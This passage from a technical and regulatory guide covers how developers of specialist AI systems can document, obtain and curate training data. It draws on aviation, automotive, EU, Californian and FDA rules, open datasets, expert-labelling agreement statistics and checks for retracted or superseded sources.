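EASA gives "complete" a more precise meaning than the AI Act does. A dataset is complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, and the applicant must define "sufficiently" in advance. Suppose the engineers divide distance into six bands, each of the two angles into five, light and weather into four each, and runway surface into three. That makes 6 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 7,200 combinations. If they require 50 images of each, they need 360,000 in total. They can then count the images for each combination and find any that have none,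 such as snow at dusk on a concrete runway seen from far to the left.

A dataset is representative if its important characteristics are distributed much as they are in operation. Representativeness can conflict with completeness. If one landing in 1,000 is in snow, a representative set of 360,000 images has only 360 with snow, spread over 1,800 combinations. Engineers can collect extra snow images to cover the domain and then weight the test results to reflect real traffic, but they must record both decisions.

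*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an edge case, where one parameter is at its limit, from a corner case, where several are at their limits at once. For example, landing at the steepest permitted angle is an edge case, which becomes a corner case if the light is also the dimmest permitted. A dataset that covers each limit separately may contain no example of the two together.

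Data coverage alone does not make the camera safe enough. If the camera makes no mistakes on 50 independent test images for one combination, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate there is below about 6%. Aviation rules generally require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. The engineers have to make the rest of the safety argument from safeguards in the aircraft's design, such as a second sensor, a pilot who can take over, and a monitor that detects when conditions are outside the domain.

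The industry's own standard, developed jointly by the American body SAE (as ARP6983) and the European body EUROCAE (as ED-324), was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. It adds a development process for machine learning to the existing aviation standards for systems, software and hardware, including stages for specifying, collecting and verifying data. The first edition is meant for supervised learning, in which people provide the right answer for each example, and for models that stop learning before they enter service. If a model kept learning in flight, the evidence its makers had submitted would no longer be valid.

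### Road vehicles and machinery

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary document for carmakers on safety and AI in road vehicles. It treats a dataset as something engineers design, with its own requirements, construction, verification, validation and maintenance. It also calls for a safety analysis of how faults in the dataset could lead to dangerous errors. For example, if night-time images of cyclists are mostly from one well-lit city, the analysis should identify the risk on unlit roads before anyone trains the model. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is provisional, and ISO must turn it into a full standard or withdraw it within six years.

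The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is binding and applies from 20 January 2027, but its data requirements are lighter. An independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as machines that contain them. It is debatable whether a model that no longer learns after sale counts as self-evolving. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and the data, development and testing processes behind it. Certain software-based safety systems must also record data about their decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year.

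Neither the technical file nor the decision log has to show that the training data was complete or representative. The AI rules that the Commission must add to machinery law by August 2028 could include such a requirement. Until then a manufacturer could reasonably use ISO/PAS 8800 or EASA's concept paper as a model, though neither would give it a presumption of conformity.

### Whether aviation's method could carry over to a language model

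Suppose a company wants to apply EASA's method to an assistant that answers questions about bridge design. It can meet several of the requirements for its own data by recording the origin of each standard in its retrieval library, logging every conversion and specifying who writes its training examples.

The difficulty begins with the operational design domain. The runway camera can produce more possible images than anyone could collect, but its engineers can cope because a few measurable physical quantities, such as distance and light, account for most of the variation that matters. Nobody has an equivalent list for engineers' questions. Two questions may have the same topic, length and bridge type, yet one may include a detail about soil that changes the answer completely. The lack of such a list explains the difficulty better than the usual explanation, which is that a language model accepts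 an unlimited range of inputs.

If the company tried to write such a list using 20 yes-or-no facts about a bridge, it would have to cover 2^20, or about a million, combinations. At 50 examples each, it would need about 52 million questions with expert answers. This assumes that the 20 facts are the right ones and that wording makes no difference. The company could then claim that its examples cover its own list, but that would be little evidence that they cover the questions engineers ask.

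It is easier to make the test set roughly representative. The company can collect real questions during a trial and test the assistant on a similar mix. But users change what they ask as they learn what a tool is good at, whereas a camera at an airport does not affect the weather. The company would have to compare its test set with recent questions every few months.

The foundation model is a more serious obstacle. EASA's requirements on origin, relevance and traceability apply to all training data, and the company cannot meet them for pretraining text it has never seen. In its concept paper, EASA allows bought-in models but asks the applicant to analyse the functions that the product does not use and to prepare to deactivate them. A bridge-design assistant does not need to write poetry or discuss medicine, but nobody can cleanly remove those abilities from a language model, because they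 share weights with the abilities the company wants.

Monitoring is also weaker for a language model. The camera's monitor can compare measured distance and light with permitted ranges, but a language model needs a second model to classify questions as inside or outside its domain, and that second model can also make mistakes. It might flag a question about tunnels as out of scope but miss one about a bridge type that isn't in any of the company's standards.

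Aviation's method works much better for parts of the assistant with a limited job. The company could define a domain for the retrieval library by listing the jurisdictions it serves, the code edition each one has adopted, and the standards that edition references. For 30 jurisdictions and 40 standards, the list would have 1,200 entries, and software can check whether the library holds the right edition for each. Engineers can also describe the inputs to a component that reads a beam's dimensions from a drawing, much as they can for the runway camera. The method offers no comparable assurance for free-form answers, so the engineer who seals the design still has to check the calculation.

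## Getting data information from the maker of the foundation model

A developer that buys its foundation model can learn about the pretraining text from what the law requires the model maker to publish or hand over, and can negotiate for confidential access to more. It can instead start from a model whose training data anyone can download, which gives much better evidence but usually a weaker assistant.

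### What model makers owe developers under Article 53

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

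A developer can insist on the documentation meant for companies like itself, which must be good enough for it to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet its own duties under the Act. Under Annex XII, this documentation must at least describe the type and provenance of the data and how the model maker curated it. Regulators can ask for considerably more, including the amount of data, how the model maker obtained and selected it, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias. Article 10 covers roughly the same matters, so the developer needs this information too, but the Act gives it to the regulator. The Act also protects trade secrets, which a reluctant model maker can cite to justify a short reply.

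The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out these duties as a form. Its transparency chapter lists each item of documentation and marks whether it goes to the AI Office, national authorities or developers. To describe the data's provenance, the model maker ticks categories such as web crawling, public datasets, data from third parties, user data and synthetic data.

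The ticked boxes are of limited use to a developer, but companies that sign the chapter also agree to answer developers' further questions, normally within 14 days, when developers need the information to comply with the Act. They also agree to keep each version of the documentation for ten years. The hypothetical clinical developer should therefore send a specific written request that names the Article 10 point it is trying to satisfy.

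Some model makers have not made that promise. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing also does not prove that a company complies with the law. The European Parliament notes that only following harmonised standards gives a company a presumption of conformity, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

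The Act also makes an exception for free and open-source models. Their makers must adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, but they do not have to give developers documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A developer may therefore have a weaker legal claim to information about a model it can download than about one it pays to access through a service.

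A developer that trains a model further may become a model maker itself. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. For the same model, computing power rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the hypothetical developer, which trained on 2 billion tokens, would have to train on about 5 trillion to reach the threshold.

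### What the public summary contains

The Commission published its template for the training summary on 24 July 2025. The table shows how the template's main items apply to the invented developer's foundation model.

| Item in the template | What the model maker might publish |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | "More than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three ranges |
| Latest date of data collection | March 2026 |
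| Public datasets | The names of the large ones, with links |
| Licensed data | That it has licences from rights holders, without naming them |
| Scraped data | The crawler's name, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of text |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its own chatbot |
| Synthetic data | Which models generated it |
| Processing | How it respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content |

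Smaller companies may list fewer domains: the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower.

Suppose the developer in our example wants to know whether the 15 trillion tokens include the outdated 2015 guideline on blood thinners. The list of domains might show that the crawler visited the website of the guideline's publisher. The developer would still not know which pages it copied, whether they contained the old guideline or the new one, or whether a filter later removed the text. Hospitals and forums may also have reposted the guideline. And if the crawler visited 10 million domains, the list omits 9 million, which could easily include the website of a small medical society.

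Article 10 concerns whether particular datasets suit a particular use. To judge whether a dataset has too little about pregnant patients, for example, a developer would need to search it or at least see how much of it covers pregnancy. A domain name does not provide that access or show that coverage. Even a complete list of domains would not show whether the data is suitable, because one medical website can hold both excellent guidelines and a comment section full of bad advice.

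The template was not designed for this purpose. Under recital 107 of the AI Act, the summary should be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, and should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. A publisher that finds its domain listed in the summary has good grounds to ask questions. Of the five claims that provenance can cover, the summary mainly helps with the one about rights.

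A developer can get some use out of the model maker's summary of its training data. The latest collection date shows how recent test questions must be to avoid contamination. If the summary names a public dataset that includes medical exam questions, the developer should not rely on a benchmark built from those questions. If it names the model that generated synthetic data, the developer can also check that model's licence and known faults.

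A summary is much more useful when readers can inspect the data it describes. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published one for its small model SmolLM3, and the Swiss universities behind Apertus published one for theirs. Both teams trained mainly on named public datasets, so a reader can go from the summary to the text itself. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), which is a safety document and not an Article 53 summary, describes the training data only in a few broad groups: public information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. A developer could not identify any individual document from this description.

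### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has required disclosure since 1 January 2026. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the law as requiring a "high-level summary of the datasets" on the company's website, covering twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, when the company collected the data, whether it bought or licensed any, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the company cleaned it. Companies may give general ranges for the amount of data.

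AB 2013 goes further than the EU template by requiring the company to explain how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose and to give the dates it first used them. But a high-level answer on either point, like a list of domains, describes the collection and not the individual documents in it.

The law can also apply to the developer, since it counts fine-tuning as modifying a system. A company that fine-tunes a model and offers legal advice to the Californian public would probably have to post its own summary. The law covers data "used by the developer to train" the system, which suggests that the company need only describe its own examples, not the pretraining text. The invented clinical assistant is probably outside the law, because the definition of a developer excludes companies that make systems for a hospital's medical staff.

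xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that datasets are valuable because they are secret. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) notes that the company relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech, property and due process.

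In early March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013, California's training data transparency law. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) notes that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule the law constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief supporting the law, which argues that large companies control what the public can learn about their systems. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, a policy group that also backs the law, expected a ruling by the end of the year and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

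xAI's argument is weak against the kind of summary that most companies would write, since a competitor gains little from learning that a model's maker used web pages and licensed books. It would be stronger against the detail that a medical developer needs, such as a list of documents or the rules for filtering them. Winning this case would therefore not help California much if it later wanted to require that detail.

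### What a contract can add

Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, observes that makers of medical devices often have little information about the datasets behind other companies' models. A contract can partly fix this. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies to review their contract terms on transparency, versions, audit rights, notice of updates and incident response, and to plan for losing the model. In the EU, the amended Article 25 requires a written agreement, which gives the developer of a high-risk system some leverage.

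Version pinning is the simplest of these contract terms. The model maker agrees to keep supplying one fixed version, so that the developer's test results and data records refer to the model that doctors are using. Without this term, a company that rents a model over the internet may be left with evidence about a model that no longer exists. The contract should also state how long the version will remain available. A developer that downloads the weights can pin the version itself by keeping the files and recording their digital fingerprint.

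An update notice tells the developer that the model is about to change. To be useful for provenance, the notice should also state whether the model maker added training data, from what kinds of sources, and up to what date. A notice that promises only better performance gives the developer no reason to retest one subject more than another.

A developer can run its own checks for unannounced changes to the model. In October 2024 Innolitics, a consultancy for medical software companies, asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to detect such changes. A nightly test is sensible, but it can show only that the answers have changed. The cause might be new training data, a different safety filter or a cheaper way of running the model.

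Audit rights offer the most information but are the hardest to obtain. Few model makers would let a customer browse their pretraining text, and a small developer has little bargaining power. A narrow request is more likely to succeed. For example, the hypothetical developer could ask the model maker to search the text for its 3,000 test cases. Any case that shares a run of 13 words with a training document would count as a match, a method OpenAI used when it tested GPT-3. The model maker would reveal only a number for each case. The developer could ask for the same search on a list of retracted papers.

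The result would still be an attestation, since the developer could not check that the search covered everything. It would be stronger if the contract let an independent auditor watch the search or choose extra documents that the model maker did not know in advance. The auditor could include some that are almost certainly in the training text, such as well-known Wikipedia pages, because a search that missed them would be unreliable.

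Model makers offer indemnities, which are promises to pay if someone sues the customer, more readily than information about their training data. Google, for example, announced in 2023 that it would protect cloud customers against claims about its use of training data. An indemnity can protect a developer financially, but it doesn't establish where any text came from. Court cases have sometimes revealed more. In June 2025 a federal judge found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. Even a customer with an indemnity could not truthfully have certified that the model's data was lawfully obtained.

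### The FDA's idea of a master file

The voluntary master file in the FDA's discussion paper would let a model maker give the regulator confidential information without disclosing it to customers. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls it a "Foundation Model Device Master File". The model maker would submit the information once, and any developer with its permission could refer to the file when applying to sell a device. Besides the provenance of the training data, the file could cover the model's architecture, known failures, results for different groups of patients, promises about updates, and whether audit logs are available.

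The FDA already accepts master files for other device components, and drug regulation has an equivalent. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, compared the idea to the situation of a gel capsule maker. The company may not want to tell a drug manufacturer exactly how it makes the capsules, but the FDA needs to know before it approves the drug.

The comparison is helpful, but it makes training data seem easier to verify than it is. A capsule has a short list of ingredients, and a chemist can test a sample of capsules against it. An FDA reviewer who received a description of 15 trillion tokens could look for obvious omissions but could hardly check the description against the model. The reviewer would mostly have to trust the description unless the agency also asked for records or access to the text.

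With a master file, the invented company could refer the FDA to the pretraining information, which would make its application more complete. But the company would not learn that information itself, so it could not use it to choose its own data or explain a strange answer to a hospital. Hall Render stresses that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the developer would remain responsible for showing that its device is safe and effective. A confidential file at the FDA also would not help the developer with a European notified body.

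The main objection is that model makers may not bother to file. Filing would be voluntary, and in a passage quoted by Innolitics, the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices bring in a small part of a large model maker's income. A detailed account of its data could also become evidence in a copyright case, and a false statement to a federal agency can be a crime. Lawyers would probably advise a company to write as little as possible or not to file.

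Innolitics suggests that disclosure could become a selling point, because developers would prefer a model that makes FDA review easier. This is plausible for smaller model makers that want medical customers, but less so for the companies with the best models, since a developer that needs the best performance will buy from them anyway. The incentive would be much stronger if the FDA began rejecting applications that lacked pretraining information, but the agency has not proposed that.

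The discussion paper attracted more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Hospitals and doctors pressed for developers to be held responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports provider groups' argument that the companies that make the tools are best placed to evaluate them. That is a fair argument about tests of the finished assistant, but a developer that bought its model knows hardly more about the pretraining data than the hospital does. Making such a developer responsible would not produce the missing information, though it would give developers a reason to demand it from model makers.

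The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include model makers and device companies, took a different approach. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to focus on a device's demonstrated performance and limitations in its intended use. The Chamber was objecting to broad claims about an AI system's "competency", not to data disclosure. Still, its approach would allow a device to pass based on its results, which would give a model maker little reason to disclose information about its data.

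### Choosing a model by what its maker discloses

A developer can avoid much of this negotiation by checking how much model makers disclose before it chooses a model. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index is a useful starting point. It scores 13 companies out of 100 on questions that cover much more than data. The average score was about 41, down from 58 for the companies in the 2024 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The averages on the data questions described earlier were even lower than the overall average.

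IBM's full marks on those questions show that a commercial model maker can disclose much about its data without publishing the whole dataset. According to the index, IBM gives outside researchers enough information to reproduce its training data and lets outside parties such as auditors see it. Such disclosure may matter more than a few points on a benchmark to a developer that needs evidence for a regulator. But the index scores companies on whether they disclose information, not on the quality of their data.

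### Starting from open training data

Several teams go further and publish the training text. The table compares four projects from 2025 with models whose makers released the weights but not the data.

| Project | Training text | Rule for including text | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | About 6 trillion tokens | Publicly available web pages, scientific papers and code | The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored about 85% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against 89% for Qwen3 32B |
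| Apertus | 15 trillion tokens | Public text, excluding websites that have opted out of AI crawling | The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 67.5% on general language tests, against 67.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8% for Qwen2.5 72B |
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes of text, used to train models on 1 and 2 trillion tokens | Public domain, or an open licence that allows any use | The 7-billion-parameter Comma models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 of the same size |
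| KL3M | More than 132 million documents | No copyright or contract terms that restrict training | The first models had 170 million and 1.7 billion parameters, too small for a fair comparison with general assistants |

OLMo 3, from the non-profit institute Ai2, came close to Qwen3 after training on about one-sixth as much text. Apertus matched the Llama model on general language tests, though these tests are weak evidence of ability in difficult medical or legal reasoning. At this level, training on open data does not in itself seem to be a serious handicap. However, the makers of the strongest commercial models spend far more on training, and by late 2026 those models were well ahead of every model in the table.

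Strict licensing leaves less text for training, which can make a model weaker. The Common Pile team excluded text under licences that forbid commercial use, and it tried to avoid text that someone had relabelled as open without owning the rights. The team compared its models with Llama models trained with similar computing power. This is a fair test of the data but a low bar, since Meta released Llama 2 in 2023. Newer models of the same size, trained on many times more text, did much better.

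For specialist work, the loss may be smaller than these scores suggest. The Common Pile contains openly licensed biomedical papers, patents and US court decisions. KL3M began as a project to train legal models and draws on court filings, statutes, regulations and company reports, most of which governments publish. A legal developer could use this text to build a small model that sorts contracts or identifies document types, and could show the source of every item, but could not expect the same model to write a good brief.

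Openness doesn't settle every claim about the data. Ai2's licence for its corpus requires only attribution, but it covers the collection, not the copyright in each web page. The Apertus project honours opt-outs by website owners, including those made after a page was first collected. Owners who never opted out still haven't given permission, so the project depends on European copyright exceptions for text and data mining. The Common Pile and KL3M offer much better evidence on rights, but none of the four projects can guarantee that its data is fit for a particular use.

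When the pretraining text is available, the developer can check its origin and fitness directly. For the hypothetical clinical assistant, the developer could search the text for the 2015 guideline on blood thinners, count the documents about pregnancy, and compare its test cases with the whole corpus. Ai2 also offers a tool that matches a model's answers to passages in the training text. The developer cannot remove a bad document from a finished model, but it can add newer guidance to its own training examples and test that subject more heavily.

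Outsiders must still take it partly on trust that the published data is complete, since a team could publish one dataset and train on another. But they can spot-check the claim by replaying part of the training, as described earlier, from the saved copies of the model that Ai2 releases, provided those copies include everything needed to resume training. Replaying 1% of OLMo 3's pretraining would mean processing about 60 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations for the larger model, or roughly 8,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. At $2.50 an hour, it would cost about $20,000. A hospital would not pay that for every product, but one auditor could do the check once for all the developers that use the model.

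Before choosing, the invented developer should measure how much accuracy its users would lose with an open model. It can add the same journals, examples and retrieval library to an open model and a closed one, then run both on its 3,000 test cases. If the closed model answers 2,700 correctly and the open one 2,670, the difference is one percentage point, and better evidence about the training data may well justify using the open model. If the open model answers only 2,400 correctly, patients would get 300 more wrong answers per 3,000 questions. The developer should then use the closed model, press its maker for the information described above, and state in its documentation what it could not find out.

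## Curating specialist data to a standard that can be defended

Curation means selecting, cleaning, labelling and excluding data for a stated purpose. A developer can only ask questions about the pretraining text, but it chooses its own training documents, examples, retrieval library and test cases, so regulators and customers can fairly expect it to explain those choices.

### Choosing documents and checking the rights to them

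The first step is to turn the intended use into written inclusion criteria. "Good medical sources" is too vague, because two people applying it would collect different documents. The invented clinical company might accept guidelines from a named list of issuing bodies that cover treating adults in hospital and are in force in the countries where it sells the assistant. It should write down what it leaves out, such as children's medicine, and state in the product's instructions that the assistant is not intended for those subjects.

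Selection criteria can also remove documents that the assistant needs, and these are harder to notice than bad documents that get through. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters adapted an open-weight model for legal, tax and news work. To keep training affordable, the team discarded more than 98% of its original data, using filters that removed documents that were very short, repetitive or badly formatted. Removing very short documents is sensible for most text, but it could exclude a drug safety alert, which may be only a few lines long. A developer can catch this by measuring the share of each document type that each rule removes. For example, a rule that removes 5% of guidelines but 90% of safety alerts needs changing.

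Next, the developer matches each source to a licence. Searching a journal, training on it and showing passages to users each require separate permission, and developers usually find a gap when they look for the clause that covers training. Chen and colleagues report checking the licences of both their data and the AI models they used. The model licences are easy to forget, and some model makers forbid customers to train competing models on their output.

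Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) set out the STANDING Together recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. They recommend recording what patients were told about the use of their data and whether they agreed to it. If this is unknown, the documentation should note that.

### Removing identifying details and duplicates

US health privacy rules offer two ways to de-identify records. An expert can determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or the developer can remove 18 types of identifier, including names, most dates other than the year, and exact ages over 89. Software removes identifiers from forms well but misses misspelled names and signatures in free text. A patient can also be recognisable without a name, for example as the only survivor of a well-known accident. The developer can check for these failures by asking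 someone outside the project to try to identify patients from a sample of the cleaned records.

Software can easily find exact duplicates. Near-duplicates, such as one judgment held in two databases with different headers, are harder to find. If they stay in the dataset, the model trains on some texts far more often than others, and copies may end up in both the training and test data, as happened with the COVID-19 scans.

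Two editions of a guideline may share 95% of their wording but differ in the recommended dose. Deduplication software that keeps the first copy it finds may delete the new edition and keep the old one. The developer should therefore compare dates before deleting near-duplicates, and have a person check pairs in which the numbers differ.

### Labelling with qualified experts

Chen and colleagues recommend matching experts to the task by sub-specialty, since an experienced cardiologist may not be qualified to label cancer cases. The developer then drafts instructions. Chen and colleagues cite a review of published instructions for human evaluators, which found that 77% had at least one recurring flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or a missing edge case.

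The experts first label a small batch of cases chosen for their difficulty, working independently, then discuss their differences and improve the instructions. They then label the full set, again independently, and reconsider only the cases on which they disagree. A neutral expert decides any that remain unresolved. If experts confer on a case before labelling it, their agreement may show only that one persuaded the other.

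Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two experts agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

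In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists sorted 50 cancer cases into four categories: supported, partially supported, unsupported and insufficient information. They agreed on 34, so pₒ is 0.68. The first oncologist used "unsupported" for 40% of the cases and each of the other labels for 20%. The published kappa implies that the second used "unsupported" for 42%. By chance, both would choose "unsupported" in 0.40 × 0.42 = 16.8% of cases and would match on another label in 0.20 × 0.58 = 11.6%. That makes pₑ 0.284, and:

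κ = (0.68 − 0.284) / (1 − 0.284) = 0.396 / 0.716 ≈ 0.55

The oncologists therefore achieved about 55% of the agreement possible beyond chance. This is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's widely used scale but "weak" on McHugh's stricter one, according to *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*. Landis and Koch described their own cut-offs as arbitrary, as *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* points out, so a developer should not treat either scale as a pass mark.

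The first oncologist labelled ten cases "insufficient information", and the second agreed on only one of them. The other nine account for more than half of the 16 disagreements. One oncologist may have applied the written definitions strictly while the other followed preferred clinical practice. The obvious remedy is to clarify the definition of "insufficient information" and relabel those cases.

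Kappa can be misleading when nearly every case has the same label. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97% of the time on one measure, yet kappa was −0.01 because almost every conversation received the top score. A developer should report the percentage agreement, the kappa and the number of cases with each label.

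Developers should also calculate agreement separately for each kind of label, because an overall average would hide the weaker ones. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists' kappa against the majority view ranged from 0.81 for hiatal hernia to 0.48 for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung.

### When experts really do disagree

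A low kappa can result from careless work, vague instructions or real professional disagreement. If experts still differ after discussing the case under clear instructions, professional disagreement is the most likely explanation.

In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), pairs of oncologists answered 500 questions about the records of patients with a blood cancer. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.69 for simple look-ups to 0.57 for questions that required combining evidence from many documents. The oncologists agreed directly on 65% of the questions, and a senior colleague reviewed the rest. Of the disagreements he resolved, 39% involved equivalent answers and 36% made no clinical difference. Only 8% were clinically significant, so the low agreement was less worrying than it first appeared.

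The team excluded the remaining 6% of questions, which may have made the test slightly easier. Even after this process, 11 of the reference answers turned out to be wrong when the team compared them with an AI system's answers.

If experts really disagree, a single "correct" label teaches the assistant to be more certain than the profession is. It also makes test results hard to interpret. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes an AI grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), a system searched French court decisions for rules that the court had applied without citing them. Of its 66 false alarms, 45 were in cases that had also divided the legal experts.

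The developer should keep each expert's label as well as the final decision. Where experts disagree, it can write training examples that present both accepted options, and report test scores for those cases separately. It should not discard them, because doctors are especially likely to ask for help with such cases.

Experts can agree closely on a label that is still unsuitable. Alderman and colleagues describe an algorithm that used patients' past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill they were. It underestimated the illness of Black patients because the health system had spent less on them. Experts could have agreed perfectly about the costs without noticing that they were a poor measure of illness.

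### Comparing the data with the patients, and protecting their privacy

The developer then compares its data with the setting where people will use the assistant. The invented company would compare the ages, diseases and types of hospital in its 3,000 test cases with those of its customers' patients. It can also compare the number of documents on each subject with the questions that doctors ask. A legal developer would count by jurisdiction and area of law, and an engineering developer by material and building code.

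This check conflicts with privacy because it depends on the details that de-identification removes. If the company sorts its cases by ten hospitals, five age bands, two sexes and six ethnic groups, it gets 600 combinations, with an average of five patients in each. The company most needs to check the advice for the smallest groups, but patients in those groups are also the easiest to recognise.

Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing only group totals when individual details could identify people. The invented company could ask each hospital to count its patients before removing the details, and merge categories until every total is at least ten. But nobody could later use these totals to check a combination the hospital did not count, such as pregnant patients with kidney disease. Two sets of totals can also reveal a person if they differ by a single patient.

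Where hospitals agree, it is better to keep the full records in the hospital's secure system and let a reviewer run new comparisons there. VDE warns that notified bodies also need a legal basis and safeguards before they see personal data, so the company should arrange the reviewer's access before the hospital deletes anything.

Alderman and colleagues recommend reporting how often a characteristic appears as "unknown" or "other". If ethnicity is unknown for 40% of the cases, a good match among the remaining 60% is weak evidence that the whole group matches.

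Privacy measures can also hide dates. MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records that Moll and colleagues used for a second test, shifts each patient's dates, which makes it hard to tell which guideline was in force when a doctor chose a treatment. Recording a broad range of years solves most of this problem with little risk to privacy.

### Finding retracted, withdrawn, overruled and superseded sources

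A document can pass every check described so far and still be unsafe to use because it has lost its authority. Language models are poor at finding such documents because they miss most retractions and too readily criticise sound work. When Thelwall asked Gemma 3 to look for clear errors in published articles, in each of eight journals it reported them in at least 97% of the articles for which it gave a usable answer. Developers need outside lists of documents that have lost their authority, and the table gives suggested intervals for refreshing those lists for a retrieval library.

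| Source | How to detect a change | How often to check | What the check may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Match its digital identifier (DOI) against retraction lists | Every working day | Problems that the journal has not yet acted on |
| Clinical guideline | Check the issuing body's website and alerts | Weekly | Old advice that the body has not reviewed |
| Court judgment | Use a citator | Daily, and whenever the assistant cites the case | A case that later courts have weakened without overruling |
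| Engineering code | Check the standards body's catalogue and each jurisdiction's adopted edition | Monthly, and on the date a new code takes effect | Local amendments |

The lists for journal articles are the best developed. Crossref's *Retraction Watch* describes a free database that Retraction Watch updates every working day. It includes many retractions that publishers never reported to Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs. Its coverage of corrections, expressions of concern and reinstatements is less complete. Software can block a retracted paper, but a person should decide what to do about an expression of concern.

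The developer should check for retractions in both the Retraction Watch database and the publishers' own notices, because a single list can miss some. In a forum thread, *Retracted articles* (2026), a user of the reference manager Zotero found that it did not flag a paper that the publisher had marked as retracted in Crossref months earlier. The user suspected that Zotero relied only on the Retraction Watch database. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) recommends how publishers should label and share retractions, but compliance is voluntary.

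Frequent checks cost little and shorten the time that a retracted paper stays in use. With quarterly checks, a retracted paper would remain in the library for about six weeks on average and three months at most. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that specialised research tools may have handled retracted papers so badly because their databases lacked regular updates.

Checking for retractions, even daily, only reveals faults that a journal has already found. The notice *Retraction* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026) withdrew a review of AI in healthcare because 25 of its 35 included studies matched no identifiable published source. A developer could have found that problem earlier by checking whether the references existed.

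For US case law, the main citators are Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. According to *Validate Your Authority* (2026), all three use teams of legal editors to analyse how later decisions treat a case. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models could do part of this work by giving five of them the full text of 236 US Supreme Court decisions that had overruled earlier cases. The best model correctly named every overruled case for 73% of the decisions. GPT-5 scored 82% on decisions since 1954 but only 35% on those before 1882. Newer models probably do better, but a developer with access to a citator has no reason to depend on them for this.

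A judgment can be bad law on one point and still good law on others, so the developer should attach a warning to the affected passage instead of deleting the case. An engineer assessing a building from 2010 may need the edition of a code that applied then, so the developer should keep superseded editions in the library, marked with their dates, and make the edition now in force the default.

No register comparable to Retraction Watch covers clinical guidelines worldwide, so the developer has to monitor each issuing body for changes. The developer should also set its own review date for guidelines that a body has left unchanged for years.

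These checks work quickly for a retrieval library, but a model that has already trained on a retracted paper is harder to correct. The developer should check the whole training set just before each run and link every example to its source. If a source later loses its authority, the developer can find the affected examples, test the assistant on that subject and leave those examples out of the next run.

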